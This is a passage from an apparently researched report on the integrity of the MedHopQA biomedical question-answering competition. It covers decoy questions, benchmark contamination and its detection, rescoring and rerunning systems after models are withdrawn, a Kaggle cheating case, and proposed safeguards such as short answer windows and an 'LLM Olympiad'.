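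Choosing the best of several runs adds a smaller error. If a team submits five equally good versions whose mistakes are unrelated, the best will score about 1.3 points above its true accuracy on average. Versions of one system share most of their mistakes, so the excess is smaller, about 0.6 points if each pair differs on 60 questions. UETQuintet gained 8.5 points between its first and fifth runs, far more than luck could explain, although luck may account for part of the final 1.1 points.

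It is unclear whether the team saw each score before preparing the next run. Nguyen and colleagues list submission numbers from 302553 to 302816. If Codabench numbers all its submissions in one sequence, the site received only 262 submissions between the team's first and last. On such a busy site, that might mean the team sent all five within a day or two. That would have left little time to redesign the system in response to a score, but enough to drop a change that didn't work.

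Organisers can use decoys to check for both luck and overfitting with unusually little effort. Every team has already answered the other 9,000 questions, so if these resemble the scored ones, organisers can establish gold answers for 1,000 of them after the deadline and rescore the leading runs without any further work from the teams. Those 1,000 questions didn't influence any earlier score, so a run that was merely lucky the first time would probably drop.

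## Can released questions contaminate later models?

Grading former decoys gives a fresh test only for runs that teams have already submitted, because a model trained later may have seen the entire pool.

Training on the questions alone probably does little to raise a model's score. The greater danger is that the questions reach the training data with answers attached. This can happen even if the organisers never release an answer, because every team that enters produces its own answers to the whole pool.

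### Where the questions go

Suppose the cystic fibrosis question is in a public pool. The first copies are on the computers of people who download the file, and they are harmless until someone shares them.

Teams that use commercial models send the questions to the model providers whenever they run their systems. DMIS Lab's system sent them to OpenAI and Google. Nguyen and colleagues sent them to OpenAI and also sent search queries based on them to Google's Custom Search service. A model provider then has both the question and its model's answer. Providers generally promise business customers not to train on their requests, but the terms of free services are often looser, and it is unclear which terms applied to the MedHopQA teams. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarks, warns that researchers can accidentally leak a test in this way. Even a well-meaning company may struggle to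 recognise and remove test questions in its data.

Teams also publish their work. DMIS Lab put its code online in February 2026, and the file list in *DMIS at BioCreative IX MedHopQA Track* (2026) includes a file named as the MedHopQA test dataset and five results files. If these are complete, anyone can match the questions to answers from a system that got 87% of the scored questions right. However, the whole repository is only 360 KB, which seems too small for five sets of 10,000 answers with explanations, so the files may contain only part of the results.

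Papers leak less. Taktashov and colleagues list ten test questions by number but give an answer they consider correct for only six. Knowing those six answers could raise a test score by at most 0.6 percentage points.

Researchers can publish questions by accident. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes a project that tested small models on restricted-access science questions. The researchers stored only a coded fingerprint of each prompt, but the models had repeated the questions in their reasoning. Before releasing their data, they searched it for the questions' wording and found 5,669 matches in 198 files. Publishing those files would have released the questions along with the models' attempts to answer them, so the researchers published only derived results and put the raw outputs under the same access terms as the benchmark.

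A company can delete exact copies of a test that web crawlers have added to its training data. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that this still leaves paraphrases, discussions, fragments of solutions and synthetic data (training text written by another model). Any of these can help a model reach the right answer.

A system with web access can also find a published answer while it works on a question, even if it was never trained on the test. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) calls this inference-time contamination. DMIS Lab lists it among the risks of its own web search, which could now find a write-up of the competition's solutions. MedHopQA is exposed because its leaderboard is still open and the strongest systems look things up.

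### What MedHopQA has released

The organisers' statements differ on whether the gold answers are public. In August 2025, the *Overview of the MedHopQA track at BioCreative IX* announced that the dataset was available on the track's website and on Codabench, and invited researchers to use the 1,000 question-answer pairs. A reader could take this to include the answers. But the organisers' 2026 paper, *MedHopQA*, describes the answers as withheld, and Taktashov and colleagues report that they are not public.

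These statements are compatible if the organisers meant that researchers could use the pairs through the open leaderboard.

The winning team's paper is harder to explain. In *Ensemble multi-retrieval methodologies with reasoning model decision in multi-step biomedical QA*, DMIS Lab reports test scores that it calculated itself. It would have needed reference answers to do this, and the paper doesn't explain where they came from. The organisers may have shared the gold answers privately, or the team may have written its own. (The paper also gives the team's leaderboard score as 84%, not the official 87.3%, so its account of the scoring may simply be imprecise.)

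The most likely position is that the 10,000 questions are public and the gold answers to the 1,000 scored ones are not.

### Do decoys help?

Decoys do almost nothing to reduce the risk of contamination through a crawler, because it copies the scored questions along with the rest. Reducing contamination was one of the organisers' reasons for including decoys.

Decoys would help if someone trained a model on only part of the pool. A random sample of 1,000 questions would contain about 100 scored ones, so even perfect recall of their answers could affect only a tenth of the test. They also slow down anyone who writes an answer key by hand, but teams produce nearly complete keys with language models as a normal part of competing, and a later model can learn from those.

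Suppose a new model would get 60% of the questions right on its own, like the organisers' baseline, but has memorised DMIS Lab's answers to one question in five. If those questions are typical, its score rises to about 65%, even though its training data contained no gold answers.

Withholding the gold answers therefore does more against contamination than adding decoys.

### What a model learns from questions alone

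A model trained on the question "Which chromosome contains the gene responsible for cystic fibrosis?" does not learn that the answer is 7, but it may become familiar with the test's topics and style. Sometimes one question will reveal part of the answer to another, as when a decoy mentions that mutations in the CFTR gene cause cystic fibrosis. A larger pool contains more of these hints, but the benefit is probably small because MedHopQA's facts come from Wikipedia, which most language models have already been trained on.

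A company could gain much more by using the questions deliberately. It could have a strong model answer them and train a weaker one on those answers. It could also have a model answer each question many times and reward it for agreeing with its own most common answer. Test-time reinforcement learning, a method of this kind introduced in 2025, raised scores on mathematics tests without using an answer key.

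Experiments on accidental exposure usually put the answers in the training data along with the questions. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted questions from seven benchmarks, with their correct answers, into the data for training a model from scratch. It repeated 8,000 questions four times each, 5,000 questions 12 times, 2,000 questions 36 times and another 2,000 questions 144 times, and kept 10,000 out for comparison.

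The researchers also inserted a separate group of questions early in training to see whether the model would forget them. They then trained it on five times as much text as a common rule recommends for a model of its size. The benefit was still statistically significant for the questions repeated 144 times and, oddly, for those repeated only four times, but not for those repeated 12 or 36 times. The researchers suspect the groups of questions differed in some other way.

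A few copies of a test that appear early in training may have little lasting effect. Copies that appear near the end are more harmful because the model has less time to forget them.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) shows how much a model can gain at that stage. The researchers took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model that had finished its main training, and trained copies of it on different sets of examples.

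| Further training | Average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 15,000 clean examples | 42.5% |
| 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all six benchmarks | 53.3% |
| 1.2 million clean examples | 61.2% |

Adding the benchmarks raised the average score by 10.8 points, more than half the gain from 1.2 million clean examples. The score rose from 22% to 40% on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, but did not change on AMC 2023, another mathematics test.

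Both experiments show what can happen once answers are attached to the questions, but they don't isolate the effect of questions without answers. Copies in prompts and repositories, which may include answers, therefore matter more than the organisers' original file.

### How large is the effect in real models?

Outside experiments, researchers rarely know what a model was trained on, but they can write a new test as similar as possible to a public one and see which models do worse on it. The best-known example is GSM1k, a private test made in 2024 to match GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. *NitiBench+* (2026) recounts that several families of models scored up to 13% lower on the private version. A revision of the GSM1k paper later lowered the largest drop to 8%, and the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop.

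A lower score on a new test doesn't prove contamination, because the new questions may be slightly harder. Differences in how far similar models' scores fall are better evidence, since harder questions should affect those models about equally.

*NitiBench+*, a benchmark on Thai law, is designed to allow this comparison. It has two sets of about 500 questions drawn in the same way, one published and the other held back for the leaderboard. The 13 models tested had almost the same scores on both sets. If a future model does much better on the published set, it has probably trained on those questions.

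More recent evidence suggests that contamination is a bigger problem for some models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that it worsened sharply in the autumn of 2026 and has reached base models, which have completed only the first stage of training. The paper compares each model's original score with an "Anti-Hack" score, which is meant to remove the benefit of leaked questions. Under one criterion, based on whether the model can reproduce the question, ERNIE-5.5-Flash's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 86.9% to 76.6%. Three other base models lost between 0.6 and 1.3 points.

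None of the four models lost more than 0.4 points on TriviaQA, a quiz with open answers. This is mildly encouraging for MedHopQA, which also uses mostly open answers. But the gold answers to these older tests have been public for years, so the comparison is only rough.

DMIS Lab's repeated experiments provide a little evidence about MedHopQA itself. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, several months after the competition, scored 78% at its default settings with one of the team's search methods, the same as GPT-4o from 2024. The newer model would probably have scored higher if the questions and good answers to them had become common in training data. Gemini 3 Pro scored much higher with the same method, at 87%. It may simply be better at searching and reading, but the scores alone can't rule out that it had been trained on some of the answers.

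### Marker strings, encryption and restricted access

A marker string is a long random code that organisers put in their files, usually with a request not to train on them. AI companies can search their data for the code and delete any document containing it. Adding the code takes organisers almost no effort, but it only works if the companies cooperate and the code stays with the questions. Someone who pastes a question into a prompt or quotes it in a paper will normally leave out the code.

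Marker strings have failed to keep test questions out of training data. OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench, a large benchmark that includes a marker string, had been mixed into GPT-4's training data by mistake. OpenAI noticed and left BIG-bench out of its reported results. A company that doesn't look for the string, or ignores it, may leave no visible sign that its model trained on the questions.

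Organisers can instead require people to accept conditions before they download a test. *QuArch* (2025), a benchmark on computer architecture, restricts access to keep its questions out of training data and prevent redistribution. It uses a language model to grade answers, so whoever operates that model sees the correct solutions. Users must run the grading model on their own machines or choose a provider that guarantees not to train on what it receives. The benchmark's software also encrypts the solutions on disk and decrypts them only in memory.

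These measures keep out crawlers and prevent some careless copying. They can't stop an authorised user from breaking the rules, and it is hard to know how many do. The science questions found in 198 files also came from a restricted benchmark, even though the researchers in that case were trying to follow the rules. In addition to these conditions, QuArch keeps another set of questions private and requires a score on it for a place on the leaderboard.

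A competition could apply similar conditions to its question pool by requiring teams to register, banning them from reposting the questions and allowing only model providers that promise not to train on requests. MedHopQA's questions have been public for well over a year, so new conditions would protect only a future pool.

### Publishing a key without the true answers

A private test requires everyone to trust one organisation to score it correctly, and teams can still overfit to it by submitting repeatedly. In *How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers Away?* (2025), Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane therefore propose publishing a key that doesn't fully reveal the answers. They give each question several logically correct answers, choose one at random and publish only that one.

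The cystic fibrosis question could become "Find the number of the chromosome that contains the gene responsible for cystic fibrosis, add either 1 or 2, and give the result." The gene is on chromosome 7, so 8 and 9 are both correct. The organisers toss a coin to choose between them and publish 8 in the answer key. Anyone who reads the key can work out only that the chromosome is 6 or 7.

Even with complete knowledge of the biology, a system that hasn't seen the key will match it on about half of such questions. How it chooses between 8 and 9 doesn't matter, because the organisers' coin toss is independent of its choice. The expected ceiling, or Bayes accuracy, is therefore 50%. With three equally likely answers per question, it would be 33%.

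A score clearly above the ceiling is a sign that the system has learned the published key. On 1,000 questions, luck adds or subtracts about 1.6 points, so a perfect system that hasn't seen the key has less than a 1% chance of scoring 54% or higher. Ishida and colleagues report that their method detected contamination accurately in experiments with a wide range of benchmarks, models and training methods.

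A weaker system can memorise a good deal of the key before it crosses this line. If it knows a fraction *a* of the true answers and has memorised a fraction *m* of the key, its expected score is

*m + (1 − m) × a/2*

| True answers the system knows | Expected score without seeing the key | Share of the key it must memorise to reach 54% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 8% |
| 84% | 42% | 21% |
| 60% | 30% | 34% |

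A system as good as UETQuintet's would thus have to memorise about a fifth of the key before its score looked suspicious, so a score below the ceiling doesn't rule out contamination.

The method also can't detect a system that learned its answers from other models. If DMIS Lab's system answered "9" to the cystic fibrosis question and a later model copied it, the copied answer would be correct but would not match the key. Across the whole test, copying could raise a weak system's match rate to about 50%, but no higher, even if every copied answer were correct.

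The method also makes estimates of accuracy less precise. A system that knows 85% of the answers would have a published score of about 42.5%, and doubling that score to estimate its true accuracy would also double the random error. Measuring that accuracy as precisely as an ordinary test does would take nearly eight times as many questions, all with gold answers. Adding 1 or 2 also works only when the answer is a number, so organisers would need another method for questions about a gene or a disease. Some systems might also fail to follow the instruction even though they know the answer.

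### Can anyone tell that a model has seen a question?

Membership inference means trying to determine whether a text was in a model's training data, usually by measuring how well the model predicts the text. *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to do this for code files.

The organisers needed models whose training data were public. They gave participants the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of StarCoder2 and kept a third model, Mellum-4B, for the final evaluation. The files came in five programming languages. Some were in the models' training data, and the others were neither exact nor near copies of anything in it.

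A program might have told the two groups of files apart by their vocabulary, without examining the model. To prevent this, the organisers trained a simple classifier on word counts and kept only the files it misclassified. They ran all submitted programs on their own hardware and contacted teams about minor faults.

They ranked the methods by AUC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen training file a higher score than a randomly chosen new one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

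| Method | Evidence it uses | AUC on StarCoder2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| SERSEM (winner) | Comments, long names and other distinctive text, plus the model's internal activity | 0.773 |
| MinK%Prob | The words the model finds least likely | 0.597 |
| Loss | Average predictability | 0.594 |
| CalibratedProbs | Average predictability, adjusted for repetition | 0.591 |
| PAC | Change in predictability when the text is altered | 0.563 |

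Participants submitted two systems, SERSEM and CalibratedProbs, and the organisers supplied the other three as baselines. SERSEM also won on Mellum, with a score of 0.753, so its success was not limited to the models its developers had practised on.

Even the best method is too weak to judge single files. If its scores for new files and for files the model had seen follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the new files would catch only about 28% of the seen ones. Competition questions would probably be even harder to judge because they are much shorter than most code files. A MedHopQA question is usually a single sentence, and in the CalibratedProbs experiments, performance dropped when files were cut to their first 200 or 300 tokens.

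Organisers would do better to check whether a model has seen the test as a whole. They could hold back 200 questions of the same kind and compare the model's average score on them with its average on the 1,000 scored questions. If a method with an AUC of 0.59 worked as well on questions as on code, the expected difference would be about four standard errors, which would be strong evidence. The decoys can't serve as the comparison group because the organisers released them too.

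However, SERSEM needs access to a model's internal activity, and the simpler methods need the probabilities it assigns to each word. Organisers can get both from open models, but commercial providers don't usually reveal them in full. The models behind MedHopQA's two leading systems would be among the hardest to check.

*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) proposes preparing the questions for such a check before release. A language model rephrases them while a secret key slightly biases its choice of words. A model trained on the questions picks up some of this bias, and someone with the key can test for it. The researchers tried this with models of 1 billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens. In one case, contamination raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, by only 5%, but left a trace they could detect. A trace at least that strong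 would appear by chance less than once in 1,000 times. Models that had not been trained on the questions showed no trace.

Because the watermark is in the questions, it could also reveal a model that learned its answers from other models, which the half-hidden key could not, as long as the watermarked wording was in the model's training data. Decoys would help because organisers could watermark all 10,000 questions, so the trace would build up over ten times as much text. They would only have to check that rephrasing had not changed the answers to the 1,000 questions that count.

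## Can anyone check a result when the system was never handed over?

Most people who read a competition result want to know whether the score is right and whether the system would get the same score again. They will never test a model for contamination.

People can check a result in three ways. They can rescore the same answers, which reveals scoring mistakes. They can rerun the same system, which shows whether it produces those answers. Or they can build a different system on the same idea, which tests the finding itself, such as the claim that searching Wikipedia helps with medical questions.

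A predictions-only competition guarantees only that the organisers can rescore the submitted predictions. Rerunning the system depends on the team and on the companies that supply its models. Anyone with the skill and money can try the idea in a new system, regardless of how the original team submitted its results.

### Rescoring the winning run

*Overview of the MedHopQA track at BioCreative IX* gives the winning string-match score as 87.3%, but the winner, DMIS Lab, reports 84% in *Ensemble multi-retrieval methodologies with reasoning model decision in multi-step biomedical QA*. The organisers' list of synonyms is unpublished, so the team had to use a stricter matching rule of its own. If that explains the whole difference, 33 more of the team's answers counted as correct under the official rules.

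However, the team also gives 84% in a table of the official leaderboard, which should not depend on the team's own scoring. That table lists UETQuintet at 83% and Insilicom at 79%, both within about a point of their official scores, so only the winner's figure is far off. The table may show an earlier version of the leaderboard or a different run.

The organisers could settle this in minutes. If the team published the file it submitted in 2025, anyone else could too, without the answer key, by uploading it to the open leaderboard. DMIS Lab has put result files online, but they may come from later experiments, because the code beside them includes a program for GPT-5.2, a model newer than the competition.

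### A test of 1,000 questions or 10,000?

Decoys can also mislead readers about what a score means. The teams' papers describe the same test in different ways.

| Team | How its paper describes the test |
|---|---|
| UETQuintet | About 10,000 questions released, 1,000 of them scored |
| Orekhovichi | 1,000 questions |
| CaresAI | 1,000 hidden questions in the introduction, a test set of 10,000 later on |
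| Bajaber and Alliheedi | A dataset of 10,000 questions |
| DMIS Lab | 10,000 expert-curated questions, all in the test set |

DMIS Lab's description is understandable, but it would lead a reader to calculate the standard error of an 87% score as 0.3 percentage points instead of 1.1, and to think that a one-point difference between two versions of the system represents 100 questions instead of ten.

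Abdel-Salam and colleagues, who competed as CaresAI, also give two sizes for the development set, first 45 questions and later an official 1,000, which is probably a slip. Their score of about 50% on that set has a standard error of 7.5 percentage points if there were 45 questions and 1.6 if there were 1,000. Organisers could prevent such confusion by giving teams a standard sentence for their papers that states how many questions were released and how many were scored.

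### Running the systems again

DMIS Lab lists the exact version of each model it used and the date of access, but these details are of limited use once a company withdraws a version.

| Model version | What it did | When the company withdraws it |
|---|---|---|
| o3-2025-04-16 | Made DMIS Lab's final decisions in 2025 | December 11, 2026 |
| gpt-4o-search-preview | Answered part of UETQuintet's fifth run | July 23, 2026 |
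| gemini-3-pro-preview | Did the searching in DMIS Lab's best 2026 version | March 9, 2026 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Powers MedHopper | Anyone with a copy can keep using it |

OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the company warned developers in June 2026 about the removal of older o3 versions. Private DevOps' *The change, and the date that matters* names the version that DMIS Lab used. Microsoft sells access to the same models on a separate retirement schedule, so o3 may remain available there for a while. The date for UETQuintet's search model comes from *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum.

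ModelsLab's *Gemini 3 Pro Preview Shutdown* gives the Gemini model's shutdown date, which is eight days after the team's stated access date. The paper appeared seven months later. By then, nobody could rerun the improved system through Google's ordinary service.

A model's name can also stay in use after the model is replaced. In 2025, developers complained that Google had redirected requests for one preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer preview without telling them. A program written for the old version would have kept working but given different answers.

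Released code helps, but it is rarely complete. Anyone who uses DMIS Lab's code, for example, must set up the Wikipedia search server separately. Two of the five commands in its instructions also misspell the name of the program they should start. These errors are easy to fix, but they suggest that nobody had followed the instructions as written.

UETQuintet's best result is harder to rerun because Nguyen and colleagues built each run on the one before, keeping some answers and replacing others. In the second run, for example, they changed only the yes/no answers. The final file therefore combines answers from several versions of the system, and running the last version from start to finish would produce a somewhat different file. The paper also abridges the prompts, so anyone rebuilding the system would have to guess the missing parts.

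Bajaber and Alliheedi print their prompts in full. Their best run scored 68.1%, exactly the official score of the team called Fluxion, so they are probably that team. Their system is simple enough to rebuild in an afternoon, as long as the Gemini Flash models remain available. But they ran the models at a temperature of 1, so the wording, and sometimes the answer, can change from run to run. If 100 of the 1,000 scored answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right between two runs, the scores would typically differ by about one point, so a rerun within two points of 68.1% would be a success.

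MedHopper is the easiest result to check because its code is public, its model runs on one gaming graphics card, and anyone can upload the resulting answers to see whether they score 55%. Taktashov and colleagues ran all 14 versions on the development questions with five random seeds (starting numbers for a program's random choices) and got identical answers each time.

That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because MedHopper always picks the most likely next word, so the seed has little effect. A better test would use a different computer, because graphics cards can round numbers slightly differently, which sometimes changes a word. An outsider would also need the same collection of about 225,000 health-related Wikipedia pages.

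### Does the finding hold in another system?

DMIS Lab later tested its own main idea, which is to search in three ways and have a model choose among the answers. The team's scores show how much this added to the best single method.

| Models used | Best single method | Full system | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 82% | 84% | 2 points |
| GPT-5.2, with Gemini 3 Pro for web search | 85% | 86% | 1 point |
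| Gemini 3 Pro, with GPT-5.2 choosing | 87% | 87% | None |

The advantage disappeared in the strongest version. DMIS Lab argues that the full system still explains its answers better, but supports this with selected examples. The gains were small from the beginning, and chance could produce a one-point gap. So the winning score is good evidence that the complete system works, but much weaker evidence that it works because it chooses among three answers.

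The organisers' broader conclusion, that substantial improvement requires techniques such as retrieval, is too strong. Several teams did gain a lot from searching, but Bajaber and Alliheedi beat the organisers' GPT-4o baseline by about eight points without it. Their model scored 43.4% with a short prompt and 68.1% with a longer one that included worked examples. Some of that gain came from formatting, since concept match rose by only 15.5 points.

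The long prompt also threatened the model with kidnapping if it answered incorrectly. When the team removed the threat, the score fell to 64.0%, a loss of 41 questions. If the two runs differed on 200 questions, chance would typically produce a gap of about 14, so the drop is probably real. This doesn't show that threats work, because the team tested one threat on one model and didn't try a harmless sentence in its place. The finding would be easy to check in a new system.

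A reader can sometimes test a finding using only the numbers in the paper. MedHopper takes extra search terms from Orphanet, a reference database of rare diseases. On 47 questions about rare diseases, Taktashov and colleagues count 26 correct answers with Orphanet and 20 without. These 47 came from a random sample of 100, so if the sample is typical, removing Orphanet should lower the score on the whole test by about six points, but the score fell by only one.

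The extra terms may have harmed other answers, or the sample may have been unusual. The researchers could find out which by repeating the count on every rare-disease question, but they would need the secret gold answers.

### What an answer file can't show

An answer file doesn't show corrections made by hand or many ordinary choices, such as which model answered each question. A stronger model answered some of the questions in UETQuintet's fifth run, which is known only from one sentence in the team's paper. The paper doesn't give the number of questions.

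A predictions file also doesn't show which tools a team used. Bajaber and Alliheedi state that they left Google's search feature switched off, and there is no reason to doubt them, but a file produced with the feature on would have looked the same.

The organisers also can't see how many versions a team tried in private, because a team that tried 50 prompts and mentioned one would submit the same kind of file as a team that tried only one. Bajaber and Alliheedi describe refining their prompt on the 45 development questions. Picking the prompt that does best on such a small set inflates its score there, which may partly explain why it did worse on the test.

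None of this suggests that any MedHopQA team broke a rule. Most of these details are public because the teams chose to report them.

### What researchers said about replication

The main survey on openness in shared tasks predates large language models. Parra Escartín and colleagues published it in 2021, but collected the answers between April and June 2017. They advertised the anonymous 30-question survey on mailing lists and social media. Of the 175 respondents, 167 knew what a shared task was. Among these, 138 had taken part in one and 65 had organised one.

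| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Do you perceive a lack of replicability in some shared tasks? | 64% yes |
| Is a lack of replicability a problem? | 81 of 89 agreed |
| Do you tend to report positive results over negative ones? | 70% leaned towards yes |
| Do you tune your system to the competition's measure more than to real use? | 66% leaned towards yes |
| Do well-resourced groups have an unfair advantage? | 81% agreed |
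| Should organisers release the data afterwards? | 83% strongly agreed |

Only 89 people answered the second question because of a fault in the form. The figures describe opinions, and people who care about transparency were probably more likely to respond. Even so, many participants were admitting to their own habits. If 70% lean towards reporting what worked, published papers will include too few failed ideas, and readers will overestimate how often the successful ones work.

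Respondents also complained that a four-page limit, common for system papers, left too little room for detail. They suggested standard templates, mandatory descriptions, containers, and remote machines on which organisers could run the code. Some thought only the best systems needed a full description, which would save work but worsen the shortage of negative results.

Later efforts, such as the REPROLANG 2020 shared task, have tried to reproduce published language-processing results directly. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (Belz et al., 2021) found that only about 14% of more than 500 repeated scores exactly matched the originals. An exact match is a strict standard, since harmless randomness can change the last digit. This work mostly concerns systems whose code or models researchers could obtain, so rerunning a rented model is likely to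 be harder, because its owner can withdraw it.

### Which remedies would help?

Organisers already use some of the possible remedies. Others exist only as proposals.

| Remedy | Status | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| System description filed with each run | In use at TREC | The team writes it |
| Code release | In use, sometimes as a condition for prizes | The code may differ from what produced the run |
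| Rerunning only the winners | In use on Kaggle | A commercial model may have changed |
| Logs of every request | Proposed for hosted endpoints | A team can edit its own logs |
| Repeated or slightly altered questions | Proposed | Honest systems are inconsistent too |
| Comparing scored questions with graded decoys | Apparently untried | Misses corrections made at random |

TREC's practice is the easiest to copy. NIST's *Runs* (2025) lists each run's submission date, a description of the system and a checksum. For a run in a biomedical track, the description names the search methods and the language model that expanded the queries. The checksum is a short code calculated from the file, and it will no longer match if someone later changes even one answer. A matching checksum shows that the file is the original, but not how the team made it.

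A description is more useful if it is binding. The team would have to file it before seeing a score, declare any human involvement, and accept disqualification if the description was false. Some teams might still lie, but they could no longer claim to have misunderstood what they had to disclose.

Logs would help organisers check such a declaration. A program could compare the system's last logged answer to each question with the uploaded answer to reveal any later edit. The organisers would have to trust the log, so a copy held by the model provider would be better evidence than one held by the team. To save effort, the organisers could request complete records for only 100 questions, chosen after the deadline.

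Rerunning only the winners would require far less computing than rerunning all 48 runs, but a small amount of cheating would still be hard to detect. If a team corrected answers by hand, it could gain 15 scored questions from about a week of checking in a pool like MedHopQA's. But if 50 scored answers change between right and wrong from one honest run to the next, the score will typically vary by seven questions, so a drop of 15 on the rerun would be suspicious but would prove little.

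For systems that rely on commercial models, the organisers could watch the team run its system on 100 new questions. If the system is right 85% of the time, its score would have a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, so this check could expose only a large discrepancy with the submitted result.

Repeated questions are an even weaker check. Organisers could put 200 questions in the pool twice, in slightly different words. A person who checks and corrects 500 of 10,000 answers at random will see only one question from about 19 of these pairs. If the system's error rate is 30%, about six of those pairs will have one corrected answer and one wrong one. A system might contradict itself on 20 pairs without anyone correcting its answers, so six more would be hard to notice.

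Decoys with known answers could also reveal that a team has obtained some of the gold answers or learned to recognise the scored questions, because such a team will do better on the scored questions than on the decoys. With the classifier described earlier, which finds 90% of the scored questions, 500 checks would raise a cheat's accuracy by 7.5 points on the scored questions but only 0.8 points on the decoys. If the organisers graded 1,000 decoys, that gap of 6.7 points would be more than three times its standard error.

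The decoys might be harder than the real questions, so organisers should compare each team's gap with those of the other teams. Even a clear gap would not show whether the cause was a leak, overfitting or luck. Cheating by hand is not worthwhile when teams can't tell decoys from real questions, but for the same reason this test would miss it. A team that corrected answers at random would improve equally on both kinds of question, so its gap would stay at zero.

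### When running the code was not enough

Organisers who receive code, as ClinIQLink's did from its single working team, can rule out hand-edited answers. If they also cut the internet connection, they can rule out secret use of an outside model. Problems can still occur, as they did in a 2019 Kaggle contest.

PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption website, offered prizes for programs that predicted how quickly an animal would find a home. Kaggle ran the programs on a hidden test. But the listings in the test had appeared on the public website, and the winning team had collected the answers there. The team disguised them as ordinary pet data in an extra dataset that its program loaded. The program used the true answer for only about one animal in ten, which kept the score believable.

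Rescoring the predictions would have confirmed the result, and so would rerunning the program, because it looked up the same answers every time. Only testing the program on new listings, or building a new system from the team's stated method, would have shown that the method was worse than it seemed.

Kaggle disqualified the team in January 2020, months after the contest ended. Another competitor, who was helping PetFinder.my use the winning program, found the hidden answers while studying its code. If the organisers had collected only predictions, there would have been no code to study.

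## What other ways are there to keep a test secret?

The PetFinder.my contest failed because the answers were on a public website before it began. Organisers who write their own questions avoid that problem, but they still have to give the questions to the systems without letting people answer them. Decoys make answering by hand slow. Organisers can also allow less time or write the questions later, and some newer methods never show the teams the questions.

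### A day to answer 85 questions

BioASQ's main task in 2025 had four batches of 85 questions, released two weeks apart. *Overview of BioASQ Tasks 13b and Synergy13 in CLEF2025* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2025) describes three phases for each batch. Teams searched the medical literature for relevant articles, answered the questions from what they had found, and then answered them again using articles that experts had picked. They had 24 hours to submit results for each phase.

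One person could check a whole batch in a day. At five minutes per question, 85 answers take about seven hours. Correcting every mistake would raise the score of a system with a 30% error rate by 30 percentage points. Almost a quarter of BioASQ questions ask for a written summary, which takes longer to check, but four people working eight hours each would have more than 20 minutes per question.

Automated systems need far less time. At 30 seconds per question, a system would finish a batch in 43 minutes and could go through it more than 30 times in a day. Even at 94 seconds per question, the slowest speed in the earlier comparison of systems, it would finish in just over two hours. Organisers could therefore cut the window to three hours, in which one person could check only 36 answers. But an honest team could then miss the deadline because of a crashed server or an awkward time zone.

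The short window helps more against contamination, because nobody can train a large model on the questions within a day. BioASQ also uses each batch only once before adding it to the public training set.

A time limit works best if the test is small, but small tests give imprecise scores. The first batch of 2025 had 17 yes/no questions, so a single answer changed the batch score by six points. A system that is right 85% of the time would have a standard error of almost nine points on that batch and about four points over all 82 yes/no questions of the year.

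If organisers gave teams 24 hours to answer a pool as large as MedHopQA's, a system that takes 30 seconds per question would need four machines to finish in time. The limit would mainly hurt teams that run models on their own hardware, since rented models can finish much sooner.

### Questions written after the systems

Organisers can write the test after teams hand over their finished systems. Contamination is then only possible where a new question happens to repeat an old one, because a model can't have trained on a question that didn't exist yet. In a predictions-only competition, however, teams keep their systems, so organisers can't check whether they changed them after the questions came out.

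Organisers can also ask questions that nobody has fully answered. BioASQ does this in a separate task called Synergy. In 2025, four experts posed 74 questions, including 27 left over from the year before, on developing topics such as infectious and rare diseases. In each of four rounds, the systems proposed articles and answers, which the experts judged. Questions that were still open returned in the next round, along with the experts' feedback.

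The experts had enough material to answer 43 of the questions after the first round and 51 after the last. Nentidis and colleagues report that for about 47% of the questions, at least one system wrote a full-length answer that satisfied the expert who had asked.

A question that is still open has no finished answer to leak. A person can still write an answer by hand, but has nowhere to copy it from. Experts have to spend time reading the responses in every round. Only five teams took part in Synergy, compared with 46 in the main task. The repeated feedback suits Synergy, which is meant to help experts and systems work together, but it would spoil an ordinary test.

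LiveBench, a general benchmark, regularly draws new questions from recent sources. This works for news and new research, but MedHopQA asks about settled facts, such as which chromosome carries the gene for cystic fibrosis. Scores from different months also come from different questions, so a rise may only mean that the newer questions were easier.

New questions have also had less checking, so a new test could easily contain more faulty ones than an established test. Even in GSM8K, a school arithmetic test that people had been using for years, Cruz and Aji report that faulty questions hid a large difference between two models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of mistakes on the original questions, but after researchers cleaned up the test, Llama made eight times as many as Claude.

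### The LLM Olympiad

In March 2026, Cruz and Aji proposed an "LLM Olympiad" that combines several of these ideas. It is modeled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants know the rules but see the problems only when the exam begins. In the LLM version, teams would not even know the type of task in advance. They might have to extract data from incident reports, answer questions from given evidence, or do something quite different.

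The organisers would publish a syllabus with the format, limits and scoring rules. A sample syllabus allows inputs of up to 12,000 characters, answers of up to 1,000 characters and 30 seconds per item. Outside authors would propose tasks, and a small committee would select, test and seal them. Teams would then submit frozen systems, as containers or endpoints, and the organisers would test them all with one harness. Afterwards, the organisers would publish the tasks, the scoring code and the harness.

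The organisers would encrypt the tasks and publish a hash of the encrypted file in advance. The hash works like the checksums on TREC runs, so once the organisers release the file, anyone can confirm that the tasks haven't changed. The hash can't show that nobody read the tasks early.

(Organisers who use decoys could publish a hash of their secret list of scored questions and gold answers. They could then prove that they had not chosen the scored questions after seeing the results.)

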